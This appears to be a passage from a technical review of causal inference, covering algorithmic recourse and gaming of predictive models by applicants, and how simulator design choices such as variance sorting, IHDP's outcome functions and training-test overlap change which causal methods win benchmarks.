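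Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, use real texts and simulate only the treatment and the outcome. In one test, the hidden confounder is whether an online post is about computers, and the true effect is 2. Without adjustment, the estimate was off by 0.153. Adjusting with a standard numerical representation of the text increased the error to 0.187. The team's method uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each text by a few active features out of many. Matching posts on selected features reduced the error to 0.031, but only 15% of the treated posts had a usable match. Results were mixed in a harder test with European Union laws, where each text can have up to five topics. All five affect the outcome, and four also affect the treatment.

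## Testing advice on what to change

Someone whom a model rejects for a loan or a job may want to know what to change. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision, such as "if input T had been 2, the model would have accepted you". Recourse is an action the person can take to get that result. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, write both as optimisation problems. A counterfactual explanation minimises the distance between the person's features and features the model accepts. Recourse minimises the cost of an action, provided the model accepts the person once the action has had its effects.

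### Inputs, actions and outcomes

Changing one input to a model can reverse its decision even when the same change in the world would not, because other inputs may change too. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a bank that lends to people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1. An applicant who earns 1 and spends 0.5 does not qualify, but would if the income input were changed to 1.5 and the spending input stayed the same. However, people who earn more usually spend more. If spending rises by half of any pay rise, a rise of 0.5 widens the gap only to 0.75, and the applicant needs a rise of 1. If spending rises by as much as income, no pay rise is enough.

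An action can also produce a favourable prediction without improving the real outcome. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a hospital that admits untested visitors if a model classifies them as unlikely to have COVID-19. Cough drops may relieve a visitor's symptoms and change the classification, but they do not cure an infection. The paper uses "acceptance" for a favourable prediction, "improvement" for a favourable real outcome, and "gaming" for acceptance without improvement.

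### Two units of score, one unit of earnings

Suppose the predictor 2T from the running example accepts anyone with a score of at least 4. A person with T = 1 and earnings Y = 3 has a score of 2, so the advice is to raise T to 2. This raises the score from 2 to 4, but earnings only from 3 to 4, because motivation and the other noise still contribute 2.

The score and the earnings end up equal only because this person started 1 above the regression line. People with T = 1 earn 2 on average, and another unit of training raises that to 3. The model accepts them anyway, with a score of 4.

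The hidden confounder causes the gap between the two increases. The predictor's slope of 2 includes the effect of the extra motivation of people who reach T = 2 on their own. Someone who trains because of the advice gets the training without that extra motivation.

The columns for T and Y are not enough to establish this, because another model generates the same table, and in that model earnings would rise by 2, as much as the score. Only the simulator gives this person's earnings both with and without the extra training.

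### Advice from estimated equations

Karimi and colleagues prove that data of any kind is generally not enough to guarantee recourse without the true equations, unless the action affects no other feature. Their methods therefore aim for a high probability of success. They test these methods on three SCMs with three features each, and on a seven-feature SCM of loan applications with variables such as education, income and savings. The table shows the percentage of people the model accepted after they followed the advice, with the effects calculated from the simulator's true equations.

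| How the method predicts an action's effects | Linear SCM | Nonlinear SCM, additive noise | SCM with non-additive noise | Loan SCM, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One set of fitted linear equations | 100 | 54 | 98 | 19 |
| One set of fitted nonlinear equations | 90 | 91 | 70 | 41 |
| Average over many possible equations (Gaussian process) | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
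| Average effect among similar people (neural network) | 89 | 98 | 100 | 94 |

The lowest-cost action takes a person only just over the threshold, so a small error in the predicted effects can mean another rejection. The methods in the last two rows add a safety margin that grows with their uncertainty, while the single fitted models have none, so some of the difference between them comes from the margin rather than better causal knowledge. The margin also raises the cost of the recommended action. On the loan data, the average cost was 15.8 with the true equations, 18.0 with the Gaussian process and 23.7 with the average effect among similar people.

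The success rate also depended on the classifier. Advice from the fitted linear equations worked for 19% of people with the linear classifier and 94% with a random forest. One likely reason is that the search tried only ten values per feature with the random forest, so the smallest change that worked usually overshot the threshold.

All of these methods need to know the causal graph. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) consider cases where several graphs fit the data equally well. For a mortgage applicant, savings may reduce debt, or debt may prevent saving. Their strict method looks for one action that works under every candidate graph, and their looser method accepts an action that works under a chosen share of them. In a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 rejected applicants, the strict method produced advice for 341 people, and the advice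 worked for 251 of them. The looser method produced advice for 436 people, but the advice worked for only 184.

A person's circumstances may also change before a second attempt. In a simulator from Plečko and colleagues, an exam score equals office hours (1 if the student attended, 0 if not) plus twice the student's ability, minus stress, plus sleep. Ability, stress and sleep are independent standard normal variables, and the pass mark is 1. Consider a student who skipped office hours and scored 0. With the same ability, stress and sleep, attending would have raised the score to 1, a pass. But if the student attends before a retake, and ability stays the same while stress and sleep take new random values, the chance of passing is 50%.

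That student would have a 29% chance of passing even if they skipped office hours again, so counting successes among people who followed the advice exaggerates its effect. If average stress is 1 higher and average sleep 1 lower before the retake, a student who attends office hours has only a 14% chance of passing.

### Accepted but not qualified

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup compared three kinds of advice on simulated data. Counterfactual explanations ignore the effects of one feature on another. Causal recourse accounts for these effects but aims only for acceptance. Improvement-focused recourse aims for a favourable real outcome. In one simulator, experience and education make a programmer skilled, and skill leads to more activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An employer's model predicts skill from experience, education and GitHub activity.

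The table shows averages over ten runs with 200 people each. Causal recourse aimed for a 90% chance of acceptance, and improvement-focused recourse for a 90% chance of a favourable outcome. "Refitted models" are other models trained on the same kind of data, before anybody followed the advice.

| Simulator | Advice | Accepted | Favourable real outcome | Accepted by refitted models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
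| Three features, all causes of the outcome | Counterfactual explanation | 100% | 41% | 60% | 3.08 |
| | Causal recourse | 100% | 47% | 72% | 2.36 |
| | Improvement-focused | 100% | 90% | 98% | 3.70 |
| Three features, one an effect of the outcome | Counterfactual explanation | 98% | 17% | 67% | 2.28 |
| | Causal recourse | 100% | 24% | 71% | 2.24 |
| | Improvement-focused | 100% | 91% | 100% | 3.00 |
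| Programming skill | Counterfactual explanation | 100% | 0% | 76% | 1.34 |
| | Causal recourse | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0.10 |
| | Improvement-focused | 96% | 96% | 96% | 10.38 |

In the programming simulator, the two acceptance-focused methods recommended only that people improve their GitHub profiles. The designers encouraged this by treating one more unit of experience or education as equal in effort to 50,000 extra code submissions. The result shows what happens when gaming is easy, but not how often it is easy.

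When every feature is a cause of the outcome, people cannot game the model, yet acceptance-focused advice left more than half of them without a favourable outcome. The model accepts anyone whose predicted chance of a favourable outcome is at least 50%, and the advice that takes the least effort to follow moves people just past that point. Part of the advantage of improvement-focused advice therefore comes from its stricter target.

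Refitting models on old data does not reliably expose gaming either. In a fourth simulator, based on COVID-19 screening, refitted models accepted at least 99% of the people who followed counterfactual explanations or individualised causal recourse, although almost nobody's real outcome had improved.

### When many people follow the advice

Gaming becomes easier to detect when a model is retrained on people who have already acted on its advice. If many applicants use software to inflate their GitHub activity, the retrained model will learn to ignore that activity and reject those applicants. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) simulates this with five types of equations and with an SCM fitted to college admissions data. Each setting has one cause and one effect of the outcome, and the effect is easier to change. On the admissions data, retraining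 cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed acceptance-focused advice by nearly 80%. Acceptance rates for people who had followed improvement-focused advice did not change in any setting.

The same team constructed a case in which advice to change a real cause stops working once enough people follow it. At first, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the model accepts everyone with a degree. It rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom score low on autonomy, an unrecorded trait that helps make people qualified. If these people follow advice to get a degree, only 18% of them will be qualified. Once these new degree holders make up a fifth of the training data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree. Autonomy did not originally influence who had a degree, but the advice links the two, creating a hidden confounder.

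Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, account for this feedback when designing the model. In each round, people respond to the current model, a known causal model determines how their features and real outcomes change, and the designer fits a new model to the results. They prove that the process converges to a stable model if people do not respond too strongly. In tests on real and partly real credit data, accounting for causal effects reduced the incentive to game the model.

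### Acceptance or improvement

Researchers disagree about what should count as success. Karimi et al. and Li et al. count a reversed decision. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup argue for improving the applicant's actual outcome, because an institution that promises to accept applicants who game the model commits itself to wrong decisions, and one that makes no promise may let applicants waste their effort. They would not require the current model to accept the applicant, since this could rule out an easier improvement that the model's predictions don't reflect. Instead, they would adapt the model so that its predictions reflect improvement.

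An applicant who needs a loan now may care more about getting approved than about improving their ability to repay. In the programming simulator, improvement-focused advice took about a hundred times as much effort to follow as causal recourse. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup accept that gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task, and that the real outcome may be hard to define in fields such as hiring. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) adds that a company can benefit from letting qualified people manipulate their features if they would otherwise be rejected because of their records.

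Some counterfactual explanations are useful without giving advice. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) gives the example of telling an applicant that she would have received the loan if she were not a woman. She cannot follow this as advice, but she can use it to challenge the decision. For that purpose, the explanation should describe the model accurately, and improvement is irrelevant.

Acceptance is a reasonable measure of advice for one applicant facing a model that will not change, but a poor one if the institution retrains the model or if a bad outcome would hurt the applicant, such as a loan they cannot repay. A simulator can report both whether the applicant is accepted and what happens to them afterward.

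### Advice under hidden confounding

Aiming for improvement does not correct the error in the running example. An analyst who assumes no hidden confounder will expect people with T = 1 to earn 4 on average after moving to T = 2. These people will earn 3 on average, and would need T = 3 to earn 4.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup prove that, without hidden confounders, an optimal predictor stays accurate when people change only causes of the outcome. Under the same assumption, König, Fokkema and colleagues prove that advice can be self-defeating only if it uses or changes effects of the outcome. Training is a cause of earnings, yet if everyone below T = 2 moved up to 2, they would earn less than 4 on average, and a flexible retrained model would reject them.

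The success rates that Karimi and colleagues report, the candidate graphs of Li and colleagues and the methods of Plečko and colleagues also rely on the assumption that there are no hidden confounders. Avasarala and colleagues take the causal effects as known, so a hidden confounder causes problems only when someone has to estimate those effects. Two findings do not depend on the assumption: recourse cannot be guaranteed without the true equations, and treating a symptom does not cure the disease.

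*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) left hidden confounders to future research. *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects* (von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that allows for them. It works with features that have only a few possible values. If two features are each yes or no, one can respond to the other in only four ways: always yes, always no, the same, or the opposite. The method considers every mix of these responses that fits the data and finds the lowest and highest expected score after an action. If the lowest is above the threshold, the advice works on average, whatever the hidden confounder's effect.

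For example, suppose a lender accepts applicants who score above 0.5. People who have taken a course score 0.8 if they have a job and 0.4 if they do not. Of those who took the course, 80% have a job, compared with 40% of the others. One applicant has no job and has not taken the course. If there is no hidden confounder, the course reduces the share of people without a job from 60% to 20%, so it would get at least two-thirds of people like this applicant into work. Their expected score after the course would be between 0.67 and 0.8. If a hidden confounder may affect both taking the course and employment, the data do not limit how the course would affect people who did not take it. The expected score for people like this applicant could then be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, so an applicant who follows advice to take the course may still be rejected.

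Knowing which pairs of features share a hidden cause can narrow the range. In preliminary experiments, von Kügelgen and colleagues found some actions with a lower bound above the threshold despite hidden confounding, but they did not report how often this happened. The method is practical only for a few features with few values each, because the number of possible responses grows so quickly.

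## How the choice of simulator changes which method wins

Testers usually recommend the method that scores best on simulated data, which makes sense only if the ranking would be similar on another reasonable simulator. Since 2021, several teams have tested this by changing one feature of a simulator and rerunning the same methods, and the winner often changed. Some methods had won because of an accidental pattern in the simulated data, and others because the simulator's equations happened to suit them. The newest winners may have done well partly because they were trained on similar simulators.

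### Sorting by variance

Consider a chain of three variables, where e1, e2 and e3 are independent standard normal noise:

X1 = e1

X2 = X1 + e2

X3 = X2 + e3

Each variable contains all the noise of the one before it plus its own, so the variances are 1, 2 and 3. Sorting the three shuffled columns from lowest to highest variance therefore recovers the causal order without any causal reasoning.

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that sorting variables by variance works on many of the simulations used to test causal discovery methods. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without loops.) Their measure, varsortability, is the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. Sorting by variance gives a correct causal order when varsortability is 1 and is no better than chance when it is 0.5.

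Designers commonly draw the size of each coefficient uniformly between 0.5 and 2 and give it a random sign. Two-thirds of the coefficients are then larger than 1 in size, so each of these adds more variance to the effect than the cause itself has. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in one team's linear simulations and above 0.71 in common nonlinear ones.

Sortnregress, a deliberately naive method, sorts the columns by variance, regresses each one on those before it, and drops weak coefficients. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two methods that had produced very accurate graphs on the same kind of simulated data.

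NOTEARS looks for the graph with the smallest total squared error, so it benefits from the same pattern. For X1 and X2, the correct arrow leaves a variance of 1 unexplained in each variable, or 2 in total. The reverse arrow leaves 2 in X2 and 0.5 in X1, or 2.5 in total, so NOTEARS chooses the correct arrow. Rescaling both columns to variance 1 makes the total 1.5 for either arrow, and the squared error no longer distinguishes them.

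Rescaling the columns changed the ranking of the methods, even though it doesn't change which variables cause which. After rescaling, NOTEARS did far worse, and sortnregress did no better than a random order. One version of GOLEM also did much worse, but a version that allows different noise variances did better than before.

In real data the scale is often arbitrary. In the running example, training (T) has variance 2 and earnings (Y) have variance 11, so sorting by variance correctly puts training first. If earnings were recorded in units ten times as large, their variance would be 0.11 and sorting would put them first. The model in which training has no effect also generates the same table, so sorting would give the same answer for it, and sortnregress would draw an arrow that does not exist. On real measurements of proteins in cells, Reisach and colleagues found a varsortability of 0.57,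 close to chance.

### What rescaling leaves behind

Many testers now rescale every column to variance 1, but this does not remove all clues to the arrows' direction. In the chain, the correlation is 0.71 between X1 and X2 and 0.82 between X2 and X3, because each new noise term is a smaller share of its variable's variance. Rescaling leaves these correlations unchanged, so a rule that points the arrows towards the stronger correlation still gets the chain right.

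No rule of this kind can work in general, because a chain running from X3 to X1 can generate exactly the same data with suitable coefficients. The rule succeeds only because designers tend to draw coefficients and noise variances from the same distributions at every position in the chain. In the 2021 study, the rule beat chance on chains with random coefficients, even after rescaling.

In *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in larger graphs. In common simulations, R², the share of a variable's variance explained by a regression on all the other variables, tends to rise along the causal order. Sorting variables by R² can match or beat established discovery methods on rescaled data.

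The pattern is not perfect. In the three-variable chain, R² is 0.50 for X1, 0.75 for X2 and 0.67 for X3, so sorting puts X1 first but swaps the other two. This happens because X3, unlike X2, has no downstream variable to help predict it. In a ten-variable chain built the same way, only the last variable is out of place.

Rescaling the finished data does not remove this pattern, because it depends on how the simulator draws its coefficients and on how many causes each variable has. Those choices have to change instead. Nobody knows how common the pattern is in real data. If it is common, using it would be reasonable, but anyone proposing a method that relies on it should state that assumption. Adding the two sorting methods to the comparison shows how much the pattern matters. If a sophisticated method does no better than sorting, its score is not evidence that it can find causes in any other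 way.

### One changed outcome function

Estimators of treatment effects can also win because of how a simulator works. The standard machine learning test for estimating how an effect varies between people is IHDP, a dataset that combines 25 real characteristics of 747 children with simulated outcomes. The children come from the Infant Health and Development Program, a trial of specialist childcare for premature babies with low birth weight. To create confounding, the dataset's designer removed the treated children with nonwhite mothers, which left 139 treated and 608 untreated children.

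An influential 2017 paper reported an average error of 0.88 on IHDP for TARNet, a neural network, and 3.8 for causal forest, a method that combines many decision trees. Curth, Svensson and colleagues, in *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, investigated the reason for this gap. (CATE, the conditional average treatment effect, is the average effect among people with given characteristics.) In the simulator, each child has a score s, which is a weighted sum of the child's characteristics. The expected outcomes are

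without treatment: exp(s + a)

with treatment: s − ω

where a and ω are constants. The effect is the difference between a straight line and an exponential curve, so it is no simpler than the outcomes themselves. This suits TARNet, which estimates the two outcomes and subtracts one from the other. Causal forest estimates the effect directly, which helps most when the effect is simpler than the outcomes.

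The team then changed one function by adding the untreated outcome to the treated one, so the effect became the straight line s − ω. The children, their treatments and their untreated outcomes stayed the same. Causal forest now had the lowest error throughout, and neural networks no longer had a clear advantage over forests.

In an invented example with a = 0 and ω = −6, children with scores of 0, 1 and 3 have effects of 5, 4.3 and −11.1 in the original simulator, and 6, 7 and 9 in the modified one. Large negative effects do occur in some versions of IHDP, and Curth and colleagues consider them hard to reconcile with the original trial, which found that the childcare helped.

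Averaging the errors across IHDP's simulations also favours TARNet, because the few versions with enormous effects dominate the average. Across the 100 versions that the team used, the standard deviation of the effect between children ranges from 0.04 to 51.51. In the versions with enormous effects, the exponential curve is very steep, and forests do badly because they predict by averaging similar cases and cannot extrapolate. In versions where the effect varied little, forests did better than neural networks, even on the original simulator.

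An earlier paper, *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2021), found the opposite advantage in ACIC2016, a set of simulations from a causal inference competition. Forests beat neural networks there, although the outcomes again included exponentials. The simulator had converted 27 count variables into yes-or-no variables before calculating the outcomes, while the methods received the original counts. Decision trees split variables at thresholds anyway, so the conversion did not put forests at a disadvantage. When both kinds of method received the converted variables, the neural networks improved substantially and the forests' performance did not change.

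The mix of settings in a benchmark also affects which method wins. Methods that estimate the effect directly had a clear advantage when the effect was the same for everyone, but indirect methods generally did best when it varied a lot. Of the 77 settings in ACIC2016, only 2 have a constant effect, while 32 have low variation and 43 have high variation, so an average over all of them should favour indirect methods.

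Curth and van der Schaar recommend changing one thing at a time by comparing a new strategy for estimating effects with older strategies that use the same kind of model, such as a forest. If a neural network with one strategy beats a forest with another, nobody can tell whether the strategy or the model made the difference. Curth and van der Schaar also suggest varying the simulator from the conditions that suit a new method best to those that suit it least.

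### Drawing simulators at random

CausalProfiler, the generator by Panayiotou and colleagues, replaces a few handwritten simulators with many random ones. The tester describes a "space of interest", which has three parts: a class of SCMs, a class of causal questions and a class of data. The settings include the number of variables, the density of arrows, the proportion of hidden variables, the type of equation, the noise distribution and the number of rows. The generator then works in four steps:

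1. It draws a random causal graph.
2. It hides some of the variables, if the tester asked for this, and uses latent projection to find the graph over the rest.
3. It draws an equation and noise for each variable. The equations can be linear functions, small neural networks or, for variables with a few possible values, lookup tables.
4. It generates the data, draws a question and computes the answer.

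By default, the values in a question come from a separate large sample, so each question describes a situation the model can produce. A question can be about an average effect, an average effect in a subgroup, or a counterfactual effect. The training data are always observational, so a tester cannot yet give a method experimental results.

The paper proves that, for SCMs whose variables have a few possible values, sufficiently flexible lookup tables give every dataset in the chosen space a probability above zero. These probabilities can still be very uneven. If a certain kind of SCM has a probability of one in a billion, a test with 500 random SCMs will almost certainly miss it.

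The coverage can be uneven. If a cause and its effect each have four possible values, only 24 of the 256 possible tables (9%) are one-to-one, meaning that each value of the cause gives a different value of the effect. With ten values each, the share is 0.04%. Linear SCMs are also unlikely to appear unless the tester specifies them. The guarantee does not apply to continuous variables.

The generator also passed most of its consistency checks. About 5% of the independence tests and about 5.5% of the intervention tests failed, while every counterfactual check held exactly. Panayiotou and colleagues attribute most of the failures to sampling error. But they had already corrected for running many tests, which should keep chance failures below 5%, so sampling error may not explain all of them. They ran these checks only on SCMs with discrete variables, whereas their main comparison of methods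 uses continuous ones.

### From lowest error to highest

That comparison tests how well four methods based on neural networks estimate average treatment effects. DCM uses diffusion, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data. CausalNF uses a chain of reversible transformations, VACA uses a network designed for graphs, and NCM replaces each equation of the SCM with a neural network. For each space, the team drew 500 SCMs and asked five questions about each. The table shows the mean error, with the share of failed runs, if any, in brackets.

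| Space | DCM | NCM | VACA | CausalNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 15–20 variables, 1,000 rows | 0.153 | 0.462 | 0.421 (53.4%) | 0.463 |
| Neural, 15–20 variables, 1,000 rows | 0.028 | 0.011 | 0.009 (5.0%) | 0.016 |
| Neural, 20–25 variables, 1,000 rows | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.009 (11.6%) | 0.016 |
| Neural, 20–25 variables, 50 rows | 0.078 | 0.010 | 0.010 (0%) | 0.036 |

DCM had by far the lowest mean error on linear SCMs but the highest on all three kinds of neural SCM. Even on linear SCMs it occasionally failed badly, with a worst error of about 34, compared with less than 10 for NCM and CausalNF.

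VACA's worst error on linear SCMs was only 2.4, but it produced no usable answer in more than half of the runs. If the averages leave out failed runs, as seems likely, they cover only the runs in which VACA worked. VACA may have failed on the same SCMs where the other methods made their largest errors, so the comparison may favor VACA. A fairer comparison would score all the methods on the SCMs that every method completed and report the failures separately.

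Averaging errors over several spaces would hide the reversal. Suppose a tester mixes linear SCMs with neural SCMs of the same size and compares DCM with NCM, neither of which ever failed. DCM has the lower overall error once about 5% of the SCMs are linear, even though NCM is better on the other 95%. The errors on linear SCMs are much larger, so they dominate the average, as a few extreme versions do on IHDP.

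Panayiotou and colleagues suggest that the neural SCMs may be easier because small random networks tend to produce smooth functions and because neural methods suit them. The true effects may also be smaller in those SCMs. The scores do not adjust for effect size, so comparing methods within a row is safer than comparing numbers between rows.

In a second experiment, the team asked counterfactual questions about SCMs with discrete variables. DCM now had a lower mean error than CausalNF in all three spaces, for example 0.197 versus 0.523 in one space with yes-or-no variables. CausalNF was 15 to 21 times faster, and in two of the spaces it avoided DCM's largest errors. The team presents these results to demonstrate the generator, not to settle which method is better.

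CausalProfiler cannot yet simulate selection bias or measurement error. A tester who wants to rank methods on data that leaves some people out has to add the selection step separately.

### Training and testing on similar simulators

Some recent methods are trained on simulated data as well as tested on it. A causal foundation model, such as ProximalFM, is a neural network that trains on a very large number of simulated SCMs and can then analyse a new table without further training. If the test simulator resembles the training simulator, a high score may reflect that similarity rather than how well the method works on other data.

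For example, a network trained only on tables from the running example can learn to halve the regression slope. It will then do perfectly on new tables from the same simulator but be wrong about every table from the rival model with no hidden cause. An independent test therefore needs more than new random numbers from the same simulator.

*FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) presents a foundation model for causal discovery trained only on data from simulated structural causal models (SCMs) with 2 to 50 variables each. Given a new data table, the model estimates the probability of each possible arrow in the causal graph and the probability that each pair of variables shares a hidden cause.

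The team took several steps to stop the network from learning shortcuts. They generated new training data continually, so it could not memorise a fixed set of tables. They shuffled the columns, because a simulator may list causes before their effects. They also rescaled the input columns, and all but one of the statistics the network receives about each pair of variables are almost independent of scale. These steps largely prevent sorting by variance, but the R² pattern survives rescaling, so the network could still learn to use it.

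The results for hidden confounders show how much the test simulator matters. The table gives F1 scores for identifying pairs of variables that share a hidden cause. F1 combines the share of true pairs that a method finds with the share of its reported pairs that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. FCI is a classical method based on independence tests, and CDFM is another foundation model.

| Test data | FCI | CDFM | FoundCause |
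|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause's own training simulator | 0.197 | 0.111 | 0.299 |
| Five partly real networks, some variables with several effects hidden | 0.202 | 0.126 | 0.152 |
| Fourteen benchmark datasets, random variables hidden | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.087 |

FCI does not train on simulated data, so its score gives a rough idea of how hard each test is. From the first test to the second, FCI's score hardly changed, while FoundCause's fell by half and it lost its lead. This suggests that part of FoundCause's advantage came from training on data similar to the first test's. All three methods did badly in the third test, so FoundCause's low score there is weaker evidence about the effect of overlap between training and test data.

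For ordinary arrows, FoundCause had the best average F1 on the fourteen benchmarks, at 0.531, narrowly ahead of a classical method called GRaSP, at 0.516. Blöbaum and colleagues averaged FoundCause's outputs over ten passes with shuffled columns and removed some doubtful arrows, but did neither for the competing methods. When they retrained the network without the part that detects hidden causes, its F1 for arrows rose to 0.571. They trained each version only once, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

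### Tests outside the training simulator

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 causal discovery methods, including FoundCause, on 1,200 new SCMs and 13 real tabular datasets with published causal graphs. A program generated 1,000 of the SCMs at random. Another 100 describe practical processes, such as how wildfire smoke affects people's behaviour and breathing, and the last 100 are built around scientific formulas. The table shows F1 scores for arrows when the methods received only observational data.

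| Method | Random SCMs | Practical processes | Scientific formulas | Real tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

FoundCause led on all three kinds of simulated data but scored below both other foundation models on the real tables. The graphs for those tables came from experts or experiments, and nobody has verified them. Errors in the graphs could lower every method's score, but they do not easily explain why FoundCause lost two-thirds of its score while CDFM lost almost nothing.

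CausalArena checks its simulated data for overlap with each foundation model's training data by listing the types of graph, equation and noise that the model's developers documented. FoundCause's documentation covers 13 of CausalArena's 16 types of equation but only 4 of its 10 types of graph. FoundCause's F1 was about 60% higher than the average of four classical methods on both documented and undocumented types. TabCausal's lead over that average was 4 percentage points smaller on undocumented types than on documented ones.

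This is evidence against simple memorisation, but the test is not strict. It considers one feature at a time, so an SCM with an unfamiliar graph may still have familiar equations. An SCM's score also counts towards every type of equation it contains, so a graph of fifty variables counts towards the undocumented type even if only one variable has an undocumented equation.

A stricter test would use SCMs whose graphs, equations and noise are all unfamiliar. It would also hide common causes differently from the training simulator, for example by giving some hidden variables causes of their own, as Sun and colleagues recommend. The designer should report how well sorting by variance and by R² works on the data. Li and colleagues mention a newer way of sampling SCMs that is intended to reduce the patterns these sorting methods exploit. Every method should get the same preparation and averaging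 steps. At least one should be a classical method such as FCI, because this helps to show whether the test is harder or just unfamiliar.

Even a good test becomes less useful after publication, because developers can train the next model on it. Li and colleagues have therefore released only half of their SCMs and plan to publish the rest gradually while adding new ones. This prevents a model from training on the secret SCMs, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar ones, because the secret and public SCMs come from the same three families. New SCMs written by other designers after a model's training has ended would be a better test.

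## What a simulated result says about real use

A method that does well on simulated data may tempt a hospital or an employment office to use it on real records. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The method gives accurate answers in the simulated worlds.
2. The simulated worlds cover the conditions that affect its accuracy.
3. The real system resembles the simulated worlds in those conditions.

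If all three are true, the method will probably work on the real system. Running the simulation supports only the first premise directly.

Suppose a tester generates a thousand tables in which training T raises earnings Y by 1 and no hidden variable affects both. A regression of Y on T gives an estimate close to 1 in almost every table, so the first premise is true. The second premise is false because none of the tables has a hidden confounder. The records in the running example do have one, and the same regression gives 2 on them.

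Adding hidden confounders of many strengths to the simulator would fix the second premise but not the third. A user would still need evidence from outside the simulator of how strongly motivation affects training and earnings in the real programme, for example from a trial or knowledge of how the programme recruits people.

### Why a failure can be conclusive

A method's failure in a simulation can disprove a claim about the method even if the simulation is unrealistic. If a developer claims that a method finds the right effect whenever certain assumptions hold, the claim covers every simulation in which they hold, so a failure in any one of them shows that the claim is false.

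The tester still has to rule out other explanations, such as a mistake in the code, too small a sample or a poorly trained method. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, faced this problem with methods that try to recover underlying causes from data such as images. They simulated the light tunnel, the box of lamps and sensors described earlier. The five causes were the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of two polarising filters.

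One method, CITRIS, received a sequence of simulated observations and a record of which cause had changed at each step. Ideally, each variable it learned would score 1 for its own cause and 0 for the others. The score for the right cause averaged 0.12, and the highest score for a wrong cause averaged 0.64.

The team searched over many settings and first checked their code on the kind of data in the original papers. But they left out a step that CITRIS's developers used to choose among trained networks, because it requires knowing the true causes, which a real user would not. The result therefore counts against CITRIS as a practitioner would run it, but it does not refute the underlying theory, which assumes unlimited data and successful training.

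### Who chooses the simulated worlds

*The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (Gentzel, Garant and Jensen, 2019) mainly warns that developers usually design the tests of their own methods. If a method returns a causal graph without loops, its developer will tend to generate data from such a graph. The developer also picks the equations, the noise and the sample size, and any of these choices can favour the method, even unintentionally. Teams make different choices, which makes their results hard to compare. A simulator also contains only the influences its designer thought of, so it can include confounders hidden from the method but not ones that nobody knows about.

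One survey covered 111 papers on causal methods from 2014 to 2018. Of the 91 that reported any test, 74 used synthetic data, and 30 of those used nothing else. Only 6 compared a method's predictions about interventions with the results of interventions in real data.

Gentzel and colleagues also checked whether methods rank the same on a simulator as on the real system it was modelled on. They used three software systems, including the database program Postgres, because they could run the same task under every setting and observe every outcome. They learned a causal model from each system's data, generated new data from that model, and compared three discovery algorithms on the real and generated data. The rankings were similar for one system but clearly different for Postgres. The experiment shows that rankings on simulated data can differ from those on real data, but it covered too few systems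 and algorithms to show how often this happens.

Poinsot and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but conclude that researchers should improve simulated tests rather than run fewer of them. They recommend starting with a simple simulation and adding one difficulty at a time, such as a hidden confounder, then selection bias, then a small sample. Researchers can then see which difficulty makes a method fail, which is rarely possible with real data.

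The two positions are closer than they sound. Gentzel and colleagues call synthetic data a first step and do not want to abandon it, and Poinsot and colleagues concede that it cannot include unknown influences. They differ mainly over the next step. Gentzel and colleagues would treat most studies without real interventional data as exploratory, while Poinsot and colleagues want researchers to test generators of partly real data on fully simulated data before relying on them.

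Poinsot and colleagues have the stronger argument when a claim is about how a method behaves under stated assumptions, because only a simulator lets the tester control those assumptions. The objection about unknown influences still holds for claims about a particular clinic or job programme, since even careful reporting cannot reveal a cause the designer did not know about.

Having different people create the simulated data and develop the methods removes one source of bias, because developers can't tailor the data to their own methods. *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (2017) reports on a 2016 competition in which one group created the datasets and 30 competitors submitted methods. Methods that could fit many shapes of relationship between treatment, covariates and outcome did better overall. Even in a competition, however, the data include only the influences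 that the designers thought of.

### Testing a method outside its assumptions

Poinsot and colleagues ran two tests of CausalNF that show why the second premise is hard to judge. CausalNF, which uses a chain of reversible transformations, assumes that each equation is smooth and reversible, so a variable's value and the values of its direct causes together determine the noise.

The first test used distorted noise, so that several different noise values had the same effect. The typical error of the counterfactual answers was 0.127 with the original equations and between 0.060 and 0.132 with the distorted ones. CausalNF seems robust to this violation, but the violation is milder than it sounds because the equations add the distorted noise to everything else. The method can therefore treat the distorted value as the noise and never needs the original. The distortions also make the noise vary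 less, which may explain part of the fall in error.

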